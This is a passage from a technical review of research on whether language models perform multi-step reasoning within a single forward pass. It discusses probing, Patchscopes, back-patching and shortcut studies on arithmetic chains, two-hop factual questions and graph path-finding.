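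Stepwise Internalization is not reliable, though. GPT-2 Small could not drop all of its steps with 11-digit numbers. Of two training runs on nine-digit numbers that differed only in their random seed, one failed. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B reached 51% without writing any steps, compared with 38% when trained on answers alone and 68% with written steps.

### Chains of up to five equations

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked inside a Mistral 7B model that had gone through Stepwise Internalization on GSM8K. The test problems were short lists of equations, such as

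E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1

followed by a question about A. Here D is 3, C is 5, B is 10 and A is 9. Yu counts the starting value as a step, so this "five-step" problem has four operations and three intermediate results. A three-line problem has two operations and one intermediate result. All the values lie between 0 and 19.

For comparison, Yu used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model with 80 layers. It had no special training for these problems, and the prompt told it to answer directly. Smaller models without such training could hardly solve the problems when answering directly. For each model, Yu saved the hidden states at the last prompt token in 2,000 problems, trained a separate linear probe for each layer on 1,600 of them, and tested the probes on the other 400. With 20 possible values, guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

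In Mistral, the values appeared in order. The probe's accuracy for each one began to rise after its accuracy for the previous one had reached a certain level. The values also appeared later in longer problems. Accuracy for the result of the first operation began to rise steeply at layer 20 in three-line problems and at layer 23 in four-line problems. In five-line problems, the early values began to appear, but B and A never did. Yu concludes that no layers were left for them.

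In Qwen's hidden states, by contrast, the probe could read the starting value and the final answer in the upper layers, but it hardly detected any intermediate results when a problem had more than one. The answer seemed to emerge in the last layers without the intermediate results appearing first. Yet Qwen was far more accurate (first column of percentages).

| Model | Lines | Operations | Original problems | Order reversed | Values divided by 10 |
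|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trained to skip steps | 3 | 2 | 78.2% | 13.7% | 10.0% |
| | 4 | 3 | 31.9% | 4.7% | 15.2% |
| | 5 | 4 | 4.8% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, prompted | 3 | 2 | 99.8% | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| | 4 | 3 | 83.2% | 41.9% | 80.5% |
| | 5 | 4 | 65.2% | 14.9% | 59.1% |

Qwen2.5 models, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters, got nearly all of these problems right when they wrote out the steps. Yu suspects that when the large model has to answer at once, it guesses from experience rather than reasoning step by step.

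### Did Mistral run out of layers?

Mistral's results fit the layer budget well. In three-line problems, the first result appears at layer 20, leaving 12 layers for the one remaining operation. In four-line problems, it appears at layer 23, leaving nine layers for two operations. That allows at most four layers for each, compared with six if the first result had still appeared at layer 20. On five-line problems, the model's accuracy is 4.8%, no better than guessing.

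The delay from layer 20 to layer 23 must arise at the last token, the only position that Yu examined. A hidden state cannot depend on later tokens, so adding a line at the end of a problem cannot change what the model computed at the lines before it. If Mistral works out D while reading "D = E − 5", it does so in the same layers no matter how many lines follow. Mistral may do all its arithmetic at the last token and need more layers for a longer problem. It may instead compute the values at earlier positions and fetch them late.

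Models trained with Stepwise Internalization can compute intermediate results at earlier positions. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined a two-layer model that had learned four-digit multiplication this way. They found that the first layer stores products of pairs of digits at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieves them. A probe restricted to the last token of the prompt would miss most of these products.

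The missing values in five-line problems are also weak evidence of a shortage of layers. The probes test for the correct values of B and A, but Mistral got about 95% of these problems wrong. It may have computed a wrong value for B early enough and then used it in the remaining steps.

Yu's changes to the format show that something other than the number of layers matters a lot. Dividing all the values by 10 turns "E = 8" into "E = 0.8" without changing the number of operations, yet Mistral's accuracy on three-line problems fell from 78.2% to 10.0%. Reading decimals may take a few extra layers, but more likely the model had not learned to handle them in this setting. Its training problems were word problems in English, so even the original equations were unfamiliar, and longer lists of them may have been even more so.

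Reversing the order is a different kind of change because a language model reads from left to right. If "A = B − 1" comes first and "E = 8" last, the model cannot work out any of the values until it reaches the final line, so it must do nearly all the work at the last few positions. Yu nonetheless treats the reversal as harmless because the reasoning steps stay almost the same. With the order reversed, Mistral solved 13.7% of the three-line problems, and the probe found the starting value but none of the others. We would expect this if the model normally does part of the work as it reads, though unfamiliarity could also explain it.

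### What Qwen's missing values mean

Reversing the order of the lines also cut Qwen's accuracy on five-line problems from 65.2% to 14.9%. If Qwen were estimating the answer from the general look of a problem, or adding up all the numbers at the last token, the order should matter less. So Qwen may well compute the intermediate results line by line, at positions the probe did not cover.

Qwen may also not need some of the intermediate results. These problems are chains of additions and subtractions, and the example above comes down to 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1. The model can total these numbers in any order, or several at a time, which would be much harder if the problems also included multiplication. So even though the intermediate results don't appear at the last token, Qwen isn't necessarily guessing.

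The technical shortcuts are less of a concern. Yu rounded Qwen's weights to 4 bits and averaged its hidden states over pairs of neighbouring layers to save computation. Information normally stays in the residual stream, so the averaging should make it slightly less clear when a value appears, but shouldn't hide the value. The probes could also still read the starting value and the answer. The small number of examples is more worrying, because each of Qwen's hidden states has 8,192 entries and a probe trained on only 1,600 examples can easily miss a value that is there.

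The comparison between Qwen and Mistral also doesn't show whether more layers help, since the models differ in size and training as well as depth. A cleaner test would use models that differ only in their number of layers. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) comes closer, with models trained from scratch on synthetic grade-school maths problems. It found that depth was crucial, and that deep, narrow models with 20 layers did very well.

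They also used probes to test whether a model's layers encode which quantities the answer requires. Probes on lower layers worked well only for quantities a step or so from the question, while probes on higher layers also worked for quantities further away. This resembles the order in which values appeared in Mistral, but these probes tested which quantities are necessary, not their values. The paper also warns against concluding that a chain of t steps needs t layers, since a single layer might carry out more than one step, perhaps less accurately.

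### Two-step tasks outside arithmetic

Studies of other tasks show more clearly how one step follows another through the layers. In *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) built 15 tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one, the model has to find the opposite of a word and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". In another, it has to name the capital of the last country in a list. The prompts contain five examples with inputs and final answers but no intermediate results, so the model must infer the two steps. The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

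In one experiment, researchers blocked the model's attention to the examples from a certain layer upwards. If the block began in a low layer, the model could not do the task. If it began somewhat higher, the model tended to give an intermediate answer, such as "slow", and if higher still, the correct "Slow". The model therefore seems to pick up the rule for opposites in lower layers than the rule for capitalisation. The experiment does not show in which layers the model applies these rules, only where it learns them from the examples.

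The researchers then tested whether the two rules exist separately inside the model. They averaged the hidden states from prompts for a two-step task and inserted this average into prompts for just one of the steps, with no examples. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave on average 66% of the improvement that real examples give. For the task with opposites and capital letters, the figure was 92% for finding opposites but only 24% for capitalising.

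Yang and colleagues used the logit lens to see when the model carries out each step. The intermediate answer ranked highest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it a few layers later. From this result, the model appears to finish the first step with enough layers left for the second.

But the lens does not show that the later layers used the intermediate answer. In several of these tasks, the intermediate and final answers are nearly the same word. A model that has settled on "slow" but not yet on the capital letter would produce the same pattern without a distinct second operation. The researchers also note that they chose pairs of steps that are easy to tell apart, and that similar steps may be harder to separate. In a further experiment, which used realistic prompts with several instructions, the model picked up formatting requirements late, between layers 17 and 20, and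 content and style requirements more gradually.

Changing a letter to upper case is probably also much easier than multiplying by 5, so it may need very few layers. A second step that requires the model to recall another fact is a harder test.

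## What do two-hop factual questions show about late results?

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to combine two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Researchers call each fact a hop and call John Lennon, whom the question never names, the bridge entity. He is the intermediate result, like the 7 in "(3 + 4) × 5 =".

Experiments with two-hop questions show that a bridge entity can appear too late for the model to use it, but they don't show that this is the usual reason for a wrong answer. When the models fail, the bridge entity typically appears in the first half of the layers, so what the remaining layers have learned to do seems to matter more than how many there are.

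### From "Imagine" to Yoko Ono

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) generated 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They tested six open models: Llama 2 7B and 13B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, and Pythia 6.9B and 12B.

A model can sometimes answer such a question without the bridge entity, for example because "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" often occur together in its training text. To filter out these shortcuts, the researchers also gave each model "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is". If a model still answered Yoko Ono, they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,000 and 75,000 questions per model.

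They sampled a few hundred successes and a few hundred failures from these. They counted a question as a failure only if the model got it wrong but answered both of its parts correctly (for example, "The performer of Imagine is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is"), so missing facts can't explain the failures.

To see when the model identifies John Lennon, Biran and colleagues used a technique from *Patchscopes* (2024), which gets a model to describe one of its hidden states in words. They ran the question and saved the hidden state at "Imagine" after a given layer. Then they ran another prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East") and ends in the placeholder "x". They replaced the hidden state at "x" with the saved one and let the model continue. If it wrote about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as present in the saved state.

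This test is lenient. The researchers inserted each saved state at every layer of the second prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted a single hit as success, so each state in a 32-layer model gets about 96 chances. A state inserted at a low layer also passes through most of the model again, so the model may identify John Lennon during the second run rather than the first. Patchscopes can therefore make the model seem to identify the bridge entity earlier than it does, much as a probe can make a result seem to appear early by doing the arithmetic itself.

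When the models answered correctly, the researchers found the same sequence in all six. The bridge entity, John Lennon, first appeared at the "Imagine" position, on average between layers 5 and 9 in the five smaller models (which have 32 to 40 layers) and at layer 27 of 80 in Llama 3 70B. In the smaller models, information then moved to the last token around layers 10 to 15, and the answer, Yoko Ono, appeared there at about layers 14 to 17. Using Patchscopes, the researchers found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of the correctly answered cases and the answer in 71% to 86%.

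In Llama 3 8B, the average layer was 8.9 for the bridge entity and 13.5 for the answer, so the second hop seems to take about five layers. If every layer could be used this way, the model would have enough layers for about six hops in one forward pass. Biran and colleagues therefore don't base their explanation on the number of layers alone. They suggest that the upper layers may lack facts that the lower layers hold, so if the bridge entity formed too high up, the model couldn't retrieve the fact it needs for the second hop.

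Earlier work had shown that models perform the first hop, but not when they do so. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) used 45,595 pairs of one-hop and two-hop prompts, covering 52 combinations of facts. It introduced a score for how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity and tested how often that score rises when the prompt is changed to describe the entity. According to Shi's *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), the paper found that models perform the first hop but often fail at the second. One possible reason is that the result of the first hop arrives late.

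### Does the bridge entity appear later when the model fails?

Biran and colleagues say that the bridge entity generally appears at higher layers in failures than in successes, as the late-result explanation predicts. Their averages support this in some models but not in others.

| Model (layers) | Successes | Failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | +0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | −0.3 |
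| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | +2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | +1.3 |

Only Llama 3 8B shows a large delay relative to its depth, and in two models the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model answers incorrectly. The averages have no measure of spread, and they exclude questions where Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. For Llama 3 8B, that is more than half of the questions.

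The choice of questions can also shift these averages by more than three layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to Llama 3 8B with a different set of two-hop questions. In the questions the model answered correctly, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 4.6 on average, rather than 8.9. So the questions Llama 3 8B fails may simply involve different kinds of entities. Obscure people, for instance, might take more layers to identify and be harder to connect to a second fact.

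Another result doesn't fit the late-result explanation well. In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes found the correct answer at the last token, although the model gave a different answer. If the model really had Yoko Ono there, it had identified the bridge entity, John Lennon, in time, and the error came later. If the extra run through the second prompt produced her name instead, the layers reported for John Lennon are also in doubt.

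Biran and colleagues also compared when information leaves the "Imagine" position. In Llama 3 8B's successes, this happens at layer 10.2 on average, just after John Lennon appears. In its failures, it happens at layer 7.5, more than four layers before he appears, as if the information had reached the last token too soon. This difference isn't good evidence for lateness, because the researchers used different criteria for the two samples. In one of their methods, they blocked the last token's attention to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time. For successes, they counted an effect only if the model lost the correct answer. For failures, they counted any change in the generated text, and such changes are probably easier to cause in low layers.

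### Back-patching

Biran and colleagues then tested whether a second pass through the lower layers would help. In back-patching, they first run the question and save a hidden state from a high layer, for example the one at the last token after layer 20. Then they run the same question again and replace the hidden state at the same position in a lower layer, such as layer 8, with the saved one. The layers above 8 process the saved state, and the model completes the sentence. This requires no training, and the researchers don't have to tell the model who the bridge entity is.

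They tried every combination of a source layer and a lower target layer. At the "Imagine" position, at least one combination gave the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model. At the last token, the range was 36% to 62%. All the Llama models did better at the last token.

These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best combination for each question after seeing the answers. A 32-layer model has 496 combinations and an 80-layer model has 3,160. If each patch had an independent one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by luck, 496 attempts would make 39% of the failures look repaired. Real patches are not independent, and the true rate of lucky hits is unknown. But it may not be tiny, since the model can recall both facts and a small disturbance might change a wrong answer to the right one.

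The successes stayed at 100%, but that figure doesn't measure how often back-patching does harm, because a question counts if even one combination leaves the answer unchanged.

A proper control would run the same search with patches that should not help. For example, researchers could insert hidden states from an unrelated question, or random vectors of the same size, and count how many failures those patches fix. They could also choose one combination of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching is not yet a practical method, because only some combinations work and nobody knows in advance which ones.

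*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) used a stricter version in models that process images as well as text, with one choice of layers for each model and task. The study then repeated the patch up to ten times to see whether the gains would grow. Accuracy fell after the first patch in all but one combination of model and task. The paper attributes this to the hidden states becoming less and less like those the layers processed in training. So extra processing steps do not help for long if a model's layers have not learned to work on their own output.

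Even if the repairs are genuine, they may have little to do with lateness. Pythia 6.9B had the highest repair rate, 66%, although its failures show no delay. Llama 3 8B, where the delay is clearest, reached only 39% at the same position. Patching the "Imagine" position in Llama 2 13B worked best with saved states from low layers. The researchers think this gives the model another chance to identify John Lennon, which would repair a first hop that was weak or failed rather than one that finished too late.

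### Is there a deadline?

A more direct test is to supply the bridge entity at a chosen layer and see whether the model can still use it. Shi did this with questions such as who the head of state of a person's country is. The prompt described the country without naming it. At the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state at one layer with the state the same layer produces for the country's name in a neutral sentence.

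Without the replacement, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 3% to 6% of the questions correctly. With a replacement at a suitable low or middle layer, they answered 20% to 26% correctly, not far below the 22% to 34% they reached when the prompt named the country. Replacements at high layers did not help. In another test, Shi taught Qwen3-4B a made-up relation between people and their holiday destinations. Supplying the destination between layers 8 and 16 raised accuracy on the second hop from 10% to 80%. When the destination was supplied at layer 24 or later, accuracy was at most 17%.

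So there is a deadline, at least for these models. In Llama 3 8B, replacements worked about equally well up to layer 10, and the benefit then faded. Biran and colleagues' averages for the same model, 8.9 for successes and 11.9 for failures, lie on either side of layer 10, but the comparison is loose because Shi used an instruction-tuned version and different questions. Shi also found that the model still uses the description in later layers. Blocking all attention to it from layer 16 upwards removed 16% of the correct answers, and the loss fell to 5% only when the blocking began at layer 18. A bridge entity that appears as late as layer 12 may therefore still be useful.

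The original *Patchscopes* study found something similar in Vicuna 13B. It could use only 46 of its 1,104 two-step questions because the model had to get both single steps right. Inserting hidden states at layers 6 to 16 worked best. Late insertions failed, probably because the model had already moved the information required for the answer to the last token.

Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, describe this kind of failure as a race between processes that run in parallel. One of their prompts mentions a fishing rod and then a bank, and ends with a question about whether the bank is a financial institution. The model has to resolve which kind of bank it is before the question's tokens take information from the word "bank". In Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, the eventual answer became visible around layer 20. Blocking attention to the sentence about the fishing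 rod lowered accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the layers. If the model resolves the meaning of "bank" after that, about 20 layers remain, but the question's tokens no longer take information from the word.

An intermediate result can therefore be too late even when the layer budget is met, meaning that enough layers remain above it. The result also has to form before later tokens stop reading from its position, which for facts seems to happen around the middle of the model.

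### Do the upper layers have the facts?

Biran and colleagues' suggestion that the upper layers lack facts is hard to check in a large model, because its training text is too big to search for every fact. It can be checked in small models trained from scratch on invented facts. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) studied models that were trained long after they had fit their training data. The models eventually began to answer new two-hop questions, a delayed improvement called grokking. They had stored the facts in their lower layers, and a second copy of some of them in the upper layers.

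Storing two copies of every fact takes less storage than memorising the answers to two-hop questions. If every entity has 20 facts, up to 400 two-hop questions start from each entity. A model that memorises has to store all of those answers as well as the facts, while a model that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact.

But training creates the second copy only for facts that the model has used as a second hop. A fact that appeared in training only by itself stays in the lower layers, so the model can't use it after finding the bridge entity. The model fails on two-hop questions that need that fact second, even though it can state both facts.

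Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found the same failure in an 8-layer model. The bridge entity formed by layer 5 whether or not the model answered correctly, so its timing was not the problem. When the model learned a fact in isolation, the answer was already present at layer 5, and the upper layers only had to turn it into an output token. A linear function could reproduce almost everything the upper layers did. These layers had never learned to look up a fact about a bridge entity.

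The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presented as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failed questions rose substantially, although the training included no two-hop questions and the model had the same number of layers. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers also improved accuracy.

Grokking may not cause this ability, though. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that a model can grok without combining facts in this way, and can learn to combine them without grokking.

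### Newly trained facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested the storage explanation in larger models. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The models learned the facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse without writing anything first.

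The researchers argue that the order in which facts are stored across the layers can't be the only cause. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, the first fact of a pair would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the model should get about 50% of the questions right. They also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. The model still performed close to chance, which doesn't support the storage explanation. However, this training also made the model worse at recalling the single facts, which weakens the test.

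The model did better when only one of the facts was new. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It got about 20% of such questions right, compared with about 65% when the question named the language. Since the people were fictional, the model can't have memorised the answers, so it must have found the bridge entity and used it within one forward pass.

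Balesni and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from how the model represents the bridge entity. The model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns that Russ is married to Hay, but it starts from "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. These two representations may differ so much that the upper layers can't use one in place of the other.

Shi's results support this idea. After ordinary fine-tuning, the hidden state at a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a given person was no closer to the new country than before. Shi then added a term to the training objective that pulls this hidden state towards the one the model has when it reads the country's name. On a version of Balesni and colleagues' questions with one new fact, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the entity outright. The number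 of layers was again unchanged. The work is a recent preprint by a single researcher and needs independent confirmation.

Models fail some two-hop questions even when the prompt supplies all the facts. A 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* tested prompts that gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and no model reliably did better, including models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Balesni and colleagues did get correct answers from Llama 3 8B with all the facts in the prompt, so the ability must depend on how a model is trained. But missing facts in the upper layers can't explain failures on questions like these.

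### Longer chains

Liu and colleagues challenge the assumption that models work through the hops in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. For two-hop questions, they confirmed Biran and colleagues' finding that the bridge entity appears before the answer. With four hops, the order was reversed. In Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at its own position only from layer 5.6.

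An answer that appears this early can't have come from three earlier steps. Liu and colleagues think the wording of the question directly triggers likely answers, and later layers select among them. When they disturbed the low layers at the last few tokens, GPT-J's answers worsened more than Llama 3 8B's, so the weaker model seems to rely more on these early guesses.

They also suggest that back-patching may work by strengthening the recall of the final answer in the low layers, rather than by giving the model time for a second hop. Biran and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures only whether the model answers correctly.

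### What carries over to arithmetic

Biran and colleagues expect other kinds of multi-step reasoning to work similarly. For arithmetic, some obstacles should be smaller and others larger.

A stored fact helps answer very few questions. To answer two-hop questions about spouses, a model's upper layers need a separate entry for every person who might be the bridge entity. The heuristics for multiplication apply to many pairs of numbers, so a second copy in the upper layers takes little capacity, and far more training examples help build it. Missing knowledge in the upper layers should therefore be less of a problem in arithmetic.

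In Llama 3 8B, results appear later in arithmetic than in two-hop factual questions. The bridge entity appears around layer 9, at its own position, which leaves about 23 layers. The result of a single calculation appears between layers 16 and 24, at the last token, which leaves 8 to 16 layers. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a shortage of layers is more plausible for arithmetic than for facts.

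The problem of form could affect both. A 7 that the model has computed in its upper layers, ready for output, may have a different representation from a 7 that it has read in the prompt. If the model learned multiplication from written numbers, its multiplication heuristics may not work on the computed 7 at all.

Models can reuse a computed number in at least one case. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied how Llama answers questions such as which month comes three months after November. The model first adds 3 and 11 to get 14, then turns 14 into February. When the researchers copied a hidden state from such a prompt into an ordinary addition prompt, the model answered 14. This worked most consistently at layer 18. Copying a hidden state from "5 + 9" into a month question could also make the model answer February. So a sum that forms in the middle layers forms early enough for a further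 step, though matching a number to one of twelve months is easier than multiplying it.

No published study seems to have tried back-patching on a problem like "(3 + 4) × 5 =". The closest is *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether four small models can detect errors such as "5 + 8 = 16". The models check the solution in their middle layers, mostly by whether the numbers in the text match one another. They compute the correct sum, 13, in higher layers, too late for that check to use it. Adding hidden states from higher layers to the residual stream in lower layers made the models much better at detecting errors.

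This is what the late-result explanation predicts, and the repair is close to back-patching. But the model only has to compare the sum with a number in the text, not calculate with it. A test on "(3 + 4) × 5 =" could also include a control that is hard to arrange with factual questions. If the lower layers use the computed sum, inserting the late hidden state from either "(2 + 4) × 5 =" or "(1 + 5) × 5 =" should change the answer to 30, since both sums are 6.

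## Is the limit a shortage of layers or of learned procedure?

A model that fails at "(3 + 4) × 5 =" may have enough layers but never have learned to use them one step after another. Training rewards any method that gives the right answer, and many problems have easier methods than working out each intermediate result. According to this rival explanation, the model learns such a shortcut and fails on problems where the shortcut doesn't work.

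For short chains of additions and subtractions, the evidence mostly points to a shortage of learned procedure. A 12-layer model can do seven operations in a row if its training problems always list the steps in order, but a model of the same size trained on mixed orders often fails at three. Adding layers alone hasn't fixed this, while adding training data has helped a great deal. But some of the gains came only in a deeper model, so the number of layers may still set a limit once a model has learned the procedure.

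### Seven steps in twelve layers

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b

followed by a question about c. Here a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. Each step after the first combines the previous result with a new number. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so values wrap around after 22 and each one fits in a single token. The training problems had one to five steps, always in the order of calculation. The researchers also removed test problems whose opening steps overlapped with those in the training data, so that the model couldn't simply recall intermediate results.

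The model solved 100% of new problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had not been trained on problems that long.

If the model does the seven steps one after another, it has fewer than two layers for each. In Llama 3 8B, the neurons that produce a sum are spread over about ten layers. The operations in the seven-step problems are easier, since there are only 1,058 ways to add or subtract two numbers modulo 23, and the model that solves them learned nothing else. Even so, one arithmetic step doesn't have to take up a large part of a model.

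The model might also have avoided working through the steps in order. Each step turns a value x into either x + n or n − x, with wrap-around, and two consecutive steps combine into one of the same kind. A model could therefore merge pairs of neighbouring steps in parallel.

Lin and colleagues used activation patching to find out what the model does. They changed the first number in a problem and swapped hidden states in blocks of two layers by two tokens. The blocks with the largest effect were at the end of each step, in higher layers for later steps. The model seems to compute *a* at the end of the first equation and then, a few layers higher, to read *a* at the end of the second equation and compute *b*.

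To check that the blocks hold results rather than the original numbers, the researchers changed the numbers while keeping one result the same, a control like that of Stolfo and colleagues. For example, "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5" and "a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10" both make d equal to 15. When the result stayed the same, patching mattered up to the point where d forms and had much less effect after it, whereas the effect continued when the result changed. So from that point on, the model mostly passes on the value of d.

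In another test, they limited how far back each token could attend. Each step is six tokens long. The model failed completely with a window of six tokens, but its accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step. So the final token doesn't need direct access to the early numbers, which it would need if the model gathered all the numbers there and added them up.

### What changes when the equations are shuffled

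When the equations come in a fixed order, the model never has to search for a variable, because the value it needs is always in the previous step. Lin and colleagues next trained the same kind of model on equations in mixed order. On five-step problems, its accuracy was 43% when the test equations came in the order of calculation and 38% when they came in reverse order.

The errors depended much more on whether an equation subtracted a number from a variable, as in "b = a − 3", or a variable from a number, as in "b = 3 − a". The table shows accuracy by the number of equations that subtract a variable. Guessing would give about 4%.

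| Steps | Order of equations | No variable subtracted | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Forward | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
| | Reversed | 100% | 73% | 15% | – | – |
| 4 | Forward | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| | Reversed | 100% | 15% | 8% | 10% | – |
| 5 | Forward | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |
| | Reversed | 90% | 10% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the model chains the numbers together. In the first example, a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, and c = 4 + b, so c is 6 + 2 − 3 + 4. Every number keeps its sign and the order doesn't matter, so the model can add them up without computing a or b or knowing which equation comes first. But if b = 3 − a instead, the signs of 6 and 2 have to flip, and the model has to work out which equations depend on which to know that.

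The shortcut accounts for most of the model's 43% accuracy. A quarter of the steps subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems (0.75⁴) contain no such step after the first, and chaining alone solves these.

Patching also supports this explanation. In three-step problems with no subtracted variable, only the positions of the numbers and the output mattered. With a subtracted variable, the position of that variable mattered too. The researchers patched a larger, 24-layer model because the small one was too inaccurate.

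A shortage of layers can't fully explain the limit on forward-order problems. The model trained on a fixed order also has 12 layers, and it solves all the five-step forward-order problems. Subtracted variables make little difference to it even with seven steps. The model trained on mixed orders has enough layers to do the same, but it has learned a different method.

### More layers or more data?

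When Lin and colleagues trained from scratch, increasing the number of layers from 12 to 24 didn't improve accuracy. Starting from a pretrained 24-layer GPT-2 helped, and enlarging the training set then helped more. The table gives this model's accuracy on the hardest five-step problems.

| Training data | Forward, three variables subtracted | Forward, four | Reversed, three | Reversed, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
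| Original | 97% | 5% | 6% | 2% |
| Twice as many problem templates | 89% | 25% | 85% | 24% |
| Ten times as many again for five steps | 92% | 47% | 90% | 44% |

The researchers stress that the model still fails on more than half of the problems in which every possible variable is subtracted, and they conclude that more data doesn't fix the underlying flaw. But on reversed problems with three subtracted variables, accuracy rose from 6% to 90% without any extra layers, so a shortage of layers didn't cause the 6% accuracy.

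Adding every possible order of each problem to the training set didn't help, though. It made the set almost 40 times as large as with one order each, but the model soon began to overfit.

### The same errors in large models

Large language models learn from text in which the relevant facts come in every order, so they might rely on the same shortcut. Lin and colleagues tested four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B) on three-step problems with values between 0 and 22. The models had to answer directly, and the researchers excluded any answers with written steps.

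With no subtracted variables, GPT-4o got almost everything right. With two, its accuracy fell to about 30%, and all four models did badly. A version written as word problems about apples gave similar results. In forward order, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 47% and then 28% as the number of subtracted variables rose from none to two, and Claude's fell from 98% to 79% and then 35%. The order of the equations mattered less.

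GPT-4o also did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them, so the number of steps predicts difficulty poorly. But a shortage of layers could still be the limit, because a model can add nine signed numbers largely in parallel, while a three-step problem with subtracted variables may require three operations in sequence.

Llama 3 70B might lack the layers for those three operations. The neurons that produce a sum in this model occupy 18 layers and end at layer 56 of 80. If each further operation took another 18 layers, the model would have room for only two operations in total. Training can fit each step into far fewer layers, as the 12-layer GPT-2 shows, but Llama's training may not have done so.

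Chaining doesn't explain everything either, since reversing the lines hurt Qwen badly in Yu's longer problems.

### Finding a path through a graph

Arithmetic always offers some shortcuts, but *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task designed to have none. The prompt lists the connections of a star-shaped graph, with a central node and several branches of equal length, and names the node at the end of one branch. The model has to name the first node on the path from the centre to that end node. All the branches look alike, the node labels are random, and the connections are listed in shuffled order. The simplest method is to start at the end of the branch and trace it back one connection at a time.

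The researchers trained each model on graphs of a single branch length and gave it only the correct answer. A small 8-layer transformer solved three-step graphs as long as they had no more than five branches, but it did no better than guessing at four steps. Models with 16 and 32 layers also failed at four steps, as did models with more attention heads or larger hidden states.

Successful training runs had two stages. The model first learned to name any node next to the centre, which is right as often as a random guess among the branches. Its accuracy then jumped to nearly 100%. In the unsuccessful four-step runs, accuracy never jumped, and the model memorised its training graphs instead. Training does not reward a method that traces only part of the path, so the model cannot learn the complete method gradually.

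Larger models did somewhat better:

| Model | Longest path it learned from final answers |
|---|---|
| Small transformer (8, 16 or 32 layers) | 3 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-8B | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o | 5 |

The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. With its hidden reasoning turned off and three worked examples in the prompt, it did better than chance on paths of up to seven steps. The figures for the larger models are probably not firm limits, because GPT-4o had only 100 training examples and the 32B models had 2,000.

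### Learning a procedure and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues distinguish between discovering a strategy and executing it. Models trained on five-step graphs could apply what they had learned to graphs with up to eight steps, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. So the large models have enough layers to do better than chance at these lengths, but they can't discover the method from long problems alone.

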